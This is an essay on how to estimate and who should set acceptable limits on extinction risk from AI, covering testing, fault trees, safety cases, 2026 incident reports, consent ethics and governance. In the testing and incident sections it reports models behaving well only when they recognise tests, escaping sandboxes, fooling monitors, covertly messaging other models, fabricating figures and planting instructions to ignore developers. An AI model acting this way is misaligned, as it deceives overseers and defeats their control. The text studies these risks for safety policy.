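The rule of 3/n assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which the system will be used. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody can predict how reliable a program will be in one environment by testing it in another. For AI, the difference between environments can be large. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and retrained the model before restoring limited use.

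A repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. Testing can rule this out only if the repaired program runs for a long time, and most of the evidence about the old version no longer counts. Retraining an AI system creates the same problem, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

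An AI model may also realise that it is in a test, which a flight computer cannot do. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, a million clean results leave the chance at 1 in 10. If it fails to recognise 1 test in 1,000 and misbehaves in those, 10,000 clean results reduce the chance to about 1 in 200,000. How much clean results show therefore depends on how often the model fails to recognise a test, which is hard to measure when the model has a reason to hide it. OpenAI now says that developers should track whether models recognise tests and should block training beyond set levels, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

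Even perfectly disguised tests would not show how a system much more capable than any human would act if it had a real opportunity to take control, which is the case that matters most. A developer could simulate that opportunity, but a superintelligence might notice flaws in the simulation that its makers had missed. If the developer gave it a real opportunity instead, a failed test would cause the disaster that testing is meant to prevent.

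### Building an estimate from parts

When engineers can't test for a rare accident directly, they break it into steps that happen more often. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards. For example, a model might reach the internet because someone has misconfigured the network, or because it breaks out of its sandbox and the monitoring system misses it. If the misconfiguration has a chance of 1 in 1,000, the breakout 1 in 100 and the miss 1 in 10, the total is

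1/1,000 + (1/100 × 1/10) = 1/500

An event tree starts where the fault tree ends and works forwards. Once the model is on the internet, staff might shut it down in time in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, it may or may not copy itself elsewhere, and so on until each branch ends in safety or harm. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that branch, so a 1 in 500 chance that the model gets out becomes a 1 in 5,000 chance that it gets out and staff fail to stop it in time.

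These calculations underestimate the risk when one cause defeats several safeguards. If a model capable enough to leave the sandbox can also fool the monitor half the time, the second route has a chance of 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000. Software engineers once hoped to avoid such failures by having separate teams write the same program. The programs failed together less often than a single program fails, but much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because the same inputs were difficult for every team. AI developers face a similar problem when they use one model to monitor another.

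Nobody has failure rates for most of the later branches, so analysts ask experts. In a careful study, they ask about each step separately, check the experts' judgement on questions with known answers, and report the range of replies as well as the average. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes AI risk modelling as still in its infancy. Most published work measures what an AI system can do, which is an input to a risk model, not an estimate of harm. Studies that do estimate probabilities tend to overlook the links between steps.

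*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is one of the most detailed public attempts to estimate existential risk from AI. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and have advanced abilities | 65% |
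| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Cutting every number by a fifth would have reduced the 5% to 1.3%, so modest disagreements at each step compound into a large disagreement about the result. Several reviewers gave their own numbers for the same steps. David Thorstad's multiplied to 0.00002% and Nate Soares's to more than 77%, almost four million times as much.

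Thorstad's estimate, spread evenly over the 49 years to 2070, is about 1 in 245 million a year, which would meet Russell's looser limit. Soares's estimate would be about three million times that limit. The six steps help readers see where the two men disagree, but not which of them a regulator should believe.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a developer produced a risk model that everyone found convincing, and it gave a 1 in a billion chance of extinction this year. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that this is only the risk if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The risk is then

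P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) the chance if it isn't. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, we get

(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The risk is a thousand times the argument's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering that figure to one in a trillion would barely change the risk. The bound of 2 × 10^-36 that physicists gave for one kind of collider disaster has the same weakness, since even a one in a billion chance of an error that led to disaster would be far larger than that bound.

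A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In the collider case, physicists had other reasons to think the experiment harmless, so the risk was probably small even if the safety argument was flawed. Someone who agrees with Evan Hubinger that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone cannot assume the same about superintelligence. If the risk is 10% when the argument fails, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw leaves a total risk of 1 in 10,000. Reducing the total to 1 in 100 million would require a chance of a flaw below 1 in 10 million, and few people can claim that for any long argument about a new technology.

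A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 10 million. But two groups of AI researchers who trained at the same laboratories may well overlook the same thing.

The formula applies to mathematical proof too. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events, and they want research into AI systems whose safety developers could prove. If developers could produce such a proof, it would be much better evidence than any number of tests. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof may contain errors, and that it applies to a formal description of a system, not the real system. A proof that a model never leaves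 its sandbox would not cover the possibility that the model persuades an employee to let it out.

### Near misses and the incidents of 2026

Nuclear regulators also learn from accidents that almost happened. After an event at a plant, such as the failure of a backup generator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. It calls the event a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The lid had held, but the Commission put the chance that the plant's faults would have led to core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

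Regulators can add these chances together. Twenty events with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each add up to 0.02 expected accidents, so regulators can estimate the accident rate before any accident has happened. This works because engineers know which safeguards remained between each event and an accident, and roughly how often each one fails.

AI companies reported many incidents in 2026. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models reached the internet, exploited security weaknesses and obtained some private data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* lists others. Models in training runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate exchanged messages through an internal file store. One model searched public code for passwords to other services and, when it found none, made up earnings figures. Another inserted instructions to ignore its developers into 27 of the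 summaries it wrote for itself. Later in September, according to thezvi, an agent used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to question a public chatbot.

These incidents show that containment was not reliable. If a developer had thought it equally likely that its sandbox fails in 1 in 1,000 test campaigns or in 1 in 10, one failure would make the higher rate a hundred times as likely as the lower one. The incidents also show that models can defeat several safeguards at once, so analysts should not multiply the safeguards' failure rates as if they were independent. OpenAI told Axios that its security had been inadequate and that its models had improved faster than expected.

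Estimating the chance of extinction from there is much harder. The Commission's calculation requires the chance that the same escape would have gone on to kill everyone, which was presumably close to zero for those models. Russell, no optimist, stressed in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* that fears of extinction do not concern present systems. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a deadly virus depends on sequence, temperature and many other details. He also said that recipes for chemical weapons are already online, but controls on materials stop most people from using them. No incident so far has tested those later barriers.

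The models that escaped were not capable of killing everyone. That barrier differs from any in a nuclear plant because developers are working hard to make the models' successors more capable. If the lid at Davis-Besse had been deliberately thinned every year, the Commission could not have used the old thickness to estimate the next year's risk. The same escape by a much stronger model would be a different event, and nobody knows how likely it is.

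The number of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many runs there were, and outsiders mostly learn about the incidents that companies choose to disclose. OpenAI has promised to publish simple cases within six working days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. More reports next year could therefore mean worse behaviour or more openness. A lack of reports would not be reassuring in itself, since a misaligned system waiting for a better opportunity would produce no near misses.

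Aviation has a better way to use incidents. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, who runs the Flight Safety Foundation, says aviation investigators try to establish what happened and prevent a repeat rather than assign blame. OpenAI did change a lot after the break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports tighter isolation and a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing it monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30. Although an hour is fast for a company, it may be too slow for a program that works at computer speed.

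David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before resigning, objects to relying on such corrections at all. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," according to The Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Learning from failures is reasonable as long as small failures come first, but nobody can promise that they will with systems that might one day kill everyone.

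### Safety cases

A safety case combines the tests, risk models and incident reports into one argument that outsiders can examine. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use one to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and defines "safe enough" as not posing an unacceptable risk. The argument therefore can't be more precise than the limit it refers to. If a company has never said how much risk it accepts, a reader can check whether the reasoning is consistent, but not whether the system is safe enough.

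On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any company continues frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new behaviour.

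The documents would cover the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account by 卜, describes how OpenAI plans to check them. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

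The dissenting report is an organised search for flaws, so it addresses the problem that Ord and his colleagues identified. Suppose a safety case has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a serious flaw, the dissenter finds nine in ten such flaws, and an undetected flaw leaves a 10% chance of extinction. The remaining risk of extinction is 1 in 2,000. This is a tenth of the risk without the report, but with one such run a year it is still 50,000 times Russell's looser limit. The search also takes place before training continues, not just before release.

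The Indian Express notes that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers, though OpenAI said in November that it now reviews safety at every stage. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because it is not designed to estimate how likely or severe the harms are. They want developers to build the risk model first and use its results in the safety case.

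Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses money and time when a run stops. The guidelines give auditors access, but outsiders can check only what they are allowed to see, and may not be allowed to report all of it. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, and METR said the company redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic promised METR staff access similar to its own employees', except to information such as the design of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes both arrangements and reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had pushed for more outside scrutiny. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

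Thezvi did not know whether OpenAI's plan would be enough but thought that, if fully carried out, it would be "miles ahead of where we are today". That seems fair. A safety case requires developers to write down assumptions that others can challenge, and it can reveal that a system is too dangerous. But it cannot by itself show that the risk is as low as 1 in 100 million when none of its evidence is that strong.

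### Who has to prove it

The people warning of extinction have the same problem, which is why Heidy Khlaaf objects that their claims are not falsifiable. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, calls percentages for doom "absolutely unscientific", although he wants governments to regulate AI. Soares argues that the details don't matter because a superintelligence would find methods beyond human imagination, which makes the objection harder to answer. If he is right, evidence against one particular method could not count against his forecast.

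The usual reply is that decisions imply a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a government approves an AI system because it expects the system to save a million lives. If officials count extinction as 8.2 billion deaths and want to save as many lives as possible, the approval makes sense only if the chance of extinction is below 1 in 8,200. By approving the system, they have acted as if the chance were that low, even if they refuse to estimate it.

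This reply is correct, but it shows only what the officials' choice commits them to, not how large the risk is. Khlaaf's standard also applies to reassuring claims. No experiment could refute the claim that AI has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of killing everyone, just as none could refute Hubinger's 10%.

Researchers can test some of the steps. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and inspectors can check this claim about one route to disaster. (The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, got in on a USB drive.) Researchers can also check whether models recognise tests or whether a sandbox contains them. Xing wants laws to rest on this kind of chain of evidence. It would improve the debate, though the final steps involve systems that don't exist yet and would remain a matter of judgement.

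Neither side can prove its case, so the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. The developer may go ahead until something terrible happens if critics must show that a system is dangerous, but has to wait if it must show that the system is safe. There are good reasons to make the developer produce the evidence: a delay is easier to reverse than extinction, and the developer has the model and the test results and stands to profit.

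AI companies have begun to accept this, at least in public statements. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The first test would be whether people can reliably monitor the model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the plan builds on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Dario Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments and independent testing on the same day, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

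Monitoring is a sensible first requirement because developers can partly test it by planting bad behaviour in a model and counting how often the monitor catches it. But if a monitor catches 999 out of 1,000 planted cases, its miss rate is known only for the kinds of cases someone thought to plant. The test also doesn't show how many real cases there will be or how bad they will be.

No developer could now prove that a superintelligence's risk of causing human extinction is below 1 in 100 million, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. Regulators could accept weaker evidence, but they would then have to accept the risk that the evidence doesn't rule out. If a developer can show only that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, it could be nearly that high, and the developer would need permission to take it from someone entitled to give it.

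## Who is entitled to set the limit

AI developers largely decide for themselves how much risk of human extinction to take, and everyone else bears that risk with them. Jacob Coxon objected to this when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Stuart Russell had made the same complaint in February. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being. Russell repeats the comparison in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press article carried by WPXI in December.

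Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers kills about 17% of the time, which is within the range of published estimates of extinction risk from AI. Russell's charge would hold at much lower odds, because people who play Russian roulette risk their own lives, while a company that builds superintelligence risks everyone's. The company would have to justify that even if the risk were one in a thousand. Russell blames governments more than executives. He thinks the head of each leading AI company wants to stop racing, but that anyone who stopped alone would lose to competitors and investors would then remove them.

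An executive could reply that they and their children face the same danger, unlike the owner of a chemical plant who lives far away from it. Sharing the danger is some evidence of good faith, but it gives nobody a right to endanger others, just as being on the bus gives a drunk driver no right to endanger the passengers.

### Actual and hypothetical consent

The simplest rule is that nobody may expose another person to a risk without that person's agreement. Surgeons follow it with patients, and NASA follows it with astronauts. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that in a whole society this rule would give every member a veto. Nobody could drive, because every car slightly endangers the pedestrians it passes, and some of those pedestrians would refuse. The rule amounts to a ban on superintelligence, because even if only one person in a million refused, 8,200 people could each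 stop it.

Opponents of superintelligence might welcome that result, but the same rule would let a single person block a spacecraft mission to deflect an asteroid if the mission had any chance of going wrong.

The usual alternative is hypothetical consent, which depends on what people would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. It permits driving, since nearly everyone gains more from roads than they lose. But nobody has actually agreed, so whoever describes the reasonable person can attribute their own opinions to that person. We can check the description to some extent for driving, because most people who are free to avoid cars use them anyway. We can't check it this way for extinction, because nobody has had a chance to show by their behaviour what risk they would accept.

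### The same risk, but different stakes

What a reasonable person would accept also depends on how long they have left to live. Suppose superintelligence gives everyone 20 more years of life if it goes well and kills everyone at once if it does not. Someone who would otherwise live another L years breaks even at a chance of death x when

(1 − x) × (L + 20) = L, which gives x = 20/(L + 20)

This calculation applies Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies to one person at a time. The last column of the table repeats it for people who gain only two years of life, for example because new treatments reach their country late.

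| Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk, 20 years gained | Break-even risk, 2 years gained |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 3.2% |
| 40 | 33% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 8 | 71% | 20% |

At any risk between 25% and 71%, a young adult with 60 years left to live and an old person with eight have opposite interests, even though both face the same chance of death. Unequal access to the benefits divides people at least as much as age does.

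These percentages are calculated as if people cared only about the length of their own lives. Many grandparents would refuse a 71% chance of killing their grandchildren, however many years they stood to gain. The formula gives the risk above which the gamble no longer serves a person's narrow self-interest, which is different from the risk that person would find acceptable.

Hypothetical consent could be used to try to remove the conflict, by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they were. Someone equally likely to have 60 or eight years left has 34 on average, so with a gain of 20 years they would break even at an extinction risk of 20/54, or 37%. The figure falls if they might also be someone the benefits never reach, or someone born a century from now. So we have to decide whose interests count before this method can produce a limit.

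### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that stands unless something outweighs it. An equitable system of risk-taking can outweigh this right if it works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can meet this condition because each driver endangers the others to a similar degree, and nearly all of them gain from being able to travel.

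Superintelligence does not easily meet either part of the test. The risk has to benefit each person exposed to it, so gains to other people do not count. Suppose a person has 60 years left and would have 80 if superintelligence went well. At a 30% risk of extinction, that person can expect 56 years (70% of 80) and is worse off. The person who gains least therefore determines the limit. For a baby with 75 years left who would gain 20 more, the limit is 21%. It falls to 2.6% if the baby would gain only two years, and to zero for someone who would gain nothing. A developer could raise the lowest of these limits by guaranteeing the benefits to everyone, which would also be a good test of its promises.

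The exchange is also one-sided, since a farmer in Bihar does not expose an AI company in San Francisco to any danger comparable to the one it imposes on him. The vaccines and electricity he has already gained from technology do not make a new danger advantageous to him, even if a defender of AI treats technology as a whole as the relevant system.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes that an analyst first list who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, and then look for troubling combinations of these roles. With AI, company executives hold all three roles. A patient with an incurable disease is exposed and may benefit from treatments AI helps develop, but does not decide. Someone those treatments never reach is only exposed. Executives would also gain fame and enormous wealth from successful AI even if it extended no one's life, so their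 willingness to take the risk is a poor guide to what others would accept.

### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

Contractualism, a theory of ethics that T. M. Scanlon developed, holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them together. They disagree about whether a complaint depends on a person's prospects beforehand (the ex ante view) or on what eventually happens to someone (the ex post view).

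Suppose a million children will each lose a leg to a disease unless they get a vaccine that kills one child in 1,000. Before vaccination, each child has a 99.9% chance of keeping the leg and a 0.1% chance of dying. That may well be better for each child than certainly losing a leg, so the ex ante view could allow the vaccine. The ex post view would forbid it, because afterwards about 1,000 children will be dead, and each will have lost far more than a leg.

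Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes this view as choosing the action that satisfies the strongest individual claim, where each person's claim depends on what a policy is worth to them in advance. At a 30% risk of extinction, the old person with eight years left gains 11.6 years of expected life, for a total of 19.6, while the young adult with 60 years left loses four. The old person has the stronger claim, so the ex ante view favours the launch. The two claims are equally strong at a risk of 37%. Hansson's rule would allow a risk of at most 25% for these two people.

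*On Ex Ante Contractualism* rejects this view because the view has consequences that few contractualists could accept. For example, it seems to allow lethal medical experiments on a few people chosen by lottery, if the results would raise everyone's life expectancy as calculated before the draw. The paper concludes that contractualists should judge ex post.

The ex post view has a different problem with extinction. A contractualist who ignores probability has to forbid driving, since driving is sure to kill someone. Some therefore weight a complaint by the probability that anyone at all will suffer the harm. The vaccine is almost certain to kill someone, so a complaint against it gets nearly full weight. A complaint against an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone gets only a thousandth of its full weight. This version would forbid a vaccine that kills about 1,000 children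 but might allow a system that causes 8.2 million expected deaths. Contractualists get this result because they do not add up complaints, and it is a good reason not to rely on contractualism alone when a risk could kill everyone.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a third version, in which an objective chance, such as that in a fair lottery, weakens a complaint but mere ignorance does not. A trained AI system's aims may already be fixed, and a developer who puts the chance of misalignment at 1% is mostly describing its own ignorance. If the system is misaligned, the people it will kill have complaints of nearly full strength. This version improves on the others in one respect, because a developer should not get credit for a low number that reflects poor understanding. But the developer cannot know in advance whether the system is misaligned, so the view is hard to use for setting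 a limit.

People often defend driving by saying that its victims receive compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims are owed any. Extinction adds a practical problem. Nobody would be left to pay or receive the money, so a developer would have to pay beforehand. At £2 million for each prevented death, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would cost £200 per person, or £1.64 trillion worldwide, and anyone who refused the money would still face the risk.

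### Votes, borders and future people

A vote could settle a dispute that neither consent nor contractualism resolves, but a majority can approve a risk that reduces the group's total expected years of life. Suppose three people have 8, 30 and 60 years left, success would add 20 years for each, and the risk of death is 39%. The oldest gains 9.1 expected years and the middle one gains half a year, so they vote yes. The youngest loses 11.2, more than the other two gain together. A vote would also exclude many of the people with the most years left, because they are children.

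Countries protect minorities from this kind of result by not letting a vote decide some things. HSE's upper limits on individual risk do the same, because they apply however much others gain. A majority could reasonably choose a limit lower than such a ceiling, but would need a much better argument to choose a higher one.

Polls do not clearly show that young people are more cautious than older people. In 2023, YouGov found that 62% of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, from any cause, against 29% of those aged 65 and over. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society in an October 2026 poll, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. However, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that adults aged 18 to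 24 were the most likely to disagree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Worries about jobs may affect young people's views of AI more than how many years they have left to live.

A national vote also leaves out most of the people at risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If American voters approved a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, they would accept about 8.2 million expected deaths, roughly 7.9 million of them in other countries. People already bear some foreign risks that they had no say in, such as fallout from a reactor across the border, but after an accident, unlike after extinction, they can usually seek compensation or press for better safety.

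People who do not yet exist have no vote. If an AI system built today kills everyone in 2060, its victims will include people born in 2040, and most theories give them the same protection as people alive now. Theories disagree more about the people who would never be born because humanity had died out. Contractualists generally think that someone who never exists has no complaint, while a person who counts all possible lives equally would regard the loss of those lives as the largest harm. Some governments appoint an official to speak for future generations, as Wales did under a 2015 law, but the Welsh commissioner can only advise and investigate.

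A decision to block superintelligence also affects people who did not agree to it. If a government blocks it for 20 years, someone may die of a disease that it could have cured. That person deserves to be heard and to be included in any vote. But patients do not normally have a right to a treatment that might kill all their neighbours, so those who want to build superintelligence need permission more than those who want to block it.

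### Who could set a limit

AI companies know their systems best, but they profit from a loose limit. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks partly on whether each company asks the public or regulators how much risk is acceptable. They gave one company zero on this criterion because they found no evidence that it had asked either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

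A national regulator can hire experts who do not gain from a launch. But how many deaths a country should risk is a question of values, and engineering expertise gives nobody special authority to answer it. Experts may also misjudge the risk, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that for everyone else, this possibility may be a dominant part of the risk. The public is therefore not necessarily irrational to fear a technology more than its regulators do. With AI, that greater fear would be reasonable, because nearly all the uncertainty in a very low risk estimate may come from possible flaws in the argument behind it.

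Legislatures have a better claim to set the limit, because they can pass binding laws and voters can remove their members. But they work slowly, and legislators think about the next election. Each legislature represents one country, though a large country's legislature could protect foreigners by choosing a strict limit.

An international body could represent everyone at risk. Russell told the US Senate, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), that one seemed essential, and that agreement should be possible because every state wants AI to stay under human control. He gave the treaties on ozone-damaging chemicals as an example. But how well the body represented people would depend heavily on its voting rules. In the UN General Assembly, each country has one vote, so a two-thirds majority could represent less than a tenth of the world's people. The Security Council gives five countries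 a veto.

The United States has also opposed the idea. Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump* reports that in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the Security Council that his government would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. The article describes the UN's new scientific panel and its "global dialogue" on AI as lacking enforcement power.

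Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lottery, who hear from experts and make recommendations. Ireland used one with 99 members to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament then put the question to a referendum, and voters repealed the ban in 2018. An assembly of 1,000 people chosen at random from the world would have about 40 Americans and 180 Indians. Such a group could not check a safety case, but it could discuss whether a disaster that kills everyone is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, a question that engineers have no special ability to answer. Its members would have no power to enforce their answer and could not be voted out.

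No body on this list has all the knowledge, independence and authority that the decision requires, but the work could be divided. A legislature could set the limit in law after a public inquiry or an assembly had examined the choice. An independent regulator could then check each system against the limit, using evidence supplied by developers. Other countries would still have no say without an agreement among governments.

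Britain has already given the public some part in decisions about nuclear risk. Frank Layfield's inquiry into the Sizewell B power station sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985, and objectors could question the plant's designers in public. Layfield thought that public opinion should be the basis for evaluating risk, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. The Health and Safety Executive published its guidelines on nuclear risk in 1988, invited comments, and issued a revised version in 1992.

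The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work on its safety goals after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It held two public workshops in 1981, published a draft for comment in 1982 and tried out a revised version for two years before adopting the goals in 1986.

In both countries, the regulator published a limit with its reasons, and people could object before it became settled policy. This falls well short of individual consent, since objectors were still bound by the result, but it is much more than AI companies have offered. The participants were mostly people who chose to take part, and neither process gave foreigners a formal role, even though a nuclear accident can harm people in other countries. Fallout from Chernobyl contaminated sheep farms in Wales in 1986, the year the Commission adopted its goals. The American process took seven years. AI companies replace their models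 every few months, so a government that wanted to copy that process would need a temporary limit, or a pause, in the meantime.

### Who decides at the end of 2026

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the EU's code of practice leaves each company to define acceptable risk, so the Commission can challenge a company's reasoning but has set no limit of its own. Nor would keeping a model off the European market protect Europeans if it escaped from a data centre in Texas.

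The United States relies mainly on promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that in June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and have their boards review the results.

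Trump called these standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord seems to have no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes, and nothing published by early October gave Trump's new task force a role in enforcing it. The task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It has told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

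CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord agreed in December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by the January date. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own rules, but under the accord the company writes those rules. Board members also answer to shareholders, who are a small part of the people at risk.

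Clayton has pointed to finance as an example to follow, because the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) worked out risk models with the industry. But in 2004 the SEC, which Clayton later chaired, began letting the largest investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, and one of those banks, Lehman Brothers, collapsed in 2008.

Some outsiders are getting a closer view of AI companies through embedded evaluation, such as the access Anthropic has promised METR. These evaluators could find out that a company is breaking its promises, but access alone does not let them stop a launch or decide what level of risk would be acceptable. American states have passed their own laws, including one in California on safety frameworks and one in Illinois on audits.

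Congress could change this in 2027. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

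Lawmakers are discussing federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for dangerous systems. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would override only weaker state laws. These measures would give the government more information and some power to intervene, but they would not set a limit on the chance of catastrophe a developer may accept.

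Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes his bill, which would create a federal AI department and make companies suspend advanced work until the department had set safety requirements. Executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades. According to TechRadar, regulators would have to define superintelligence precisely enough to enforce the ban. A ban passed by Congress would have more democratic authority than a company's decision to go ahead, but it would also bind later generations who might know how to build such a system safely.

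### What the public has been asked

No sound survey seems to have asked a representative sample of people what probability of human extinction from AI they would accept, and in return for what. Pollsters have asked people how likely they think extinction is, how worried they are, and how fast AI development should go.

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that the median answer among all US adults would be 15% and the mean 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and around 13% of people would have answered exactly zero. These answers show how much risk people expect, and someone who expects a 15% risk may think that even 0.1% is far too much to accept. Rethink Priorities also warned that people may not understand what different probabilities mean, and that the wording could easily change their answers.

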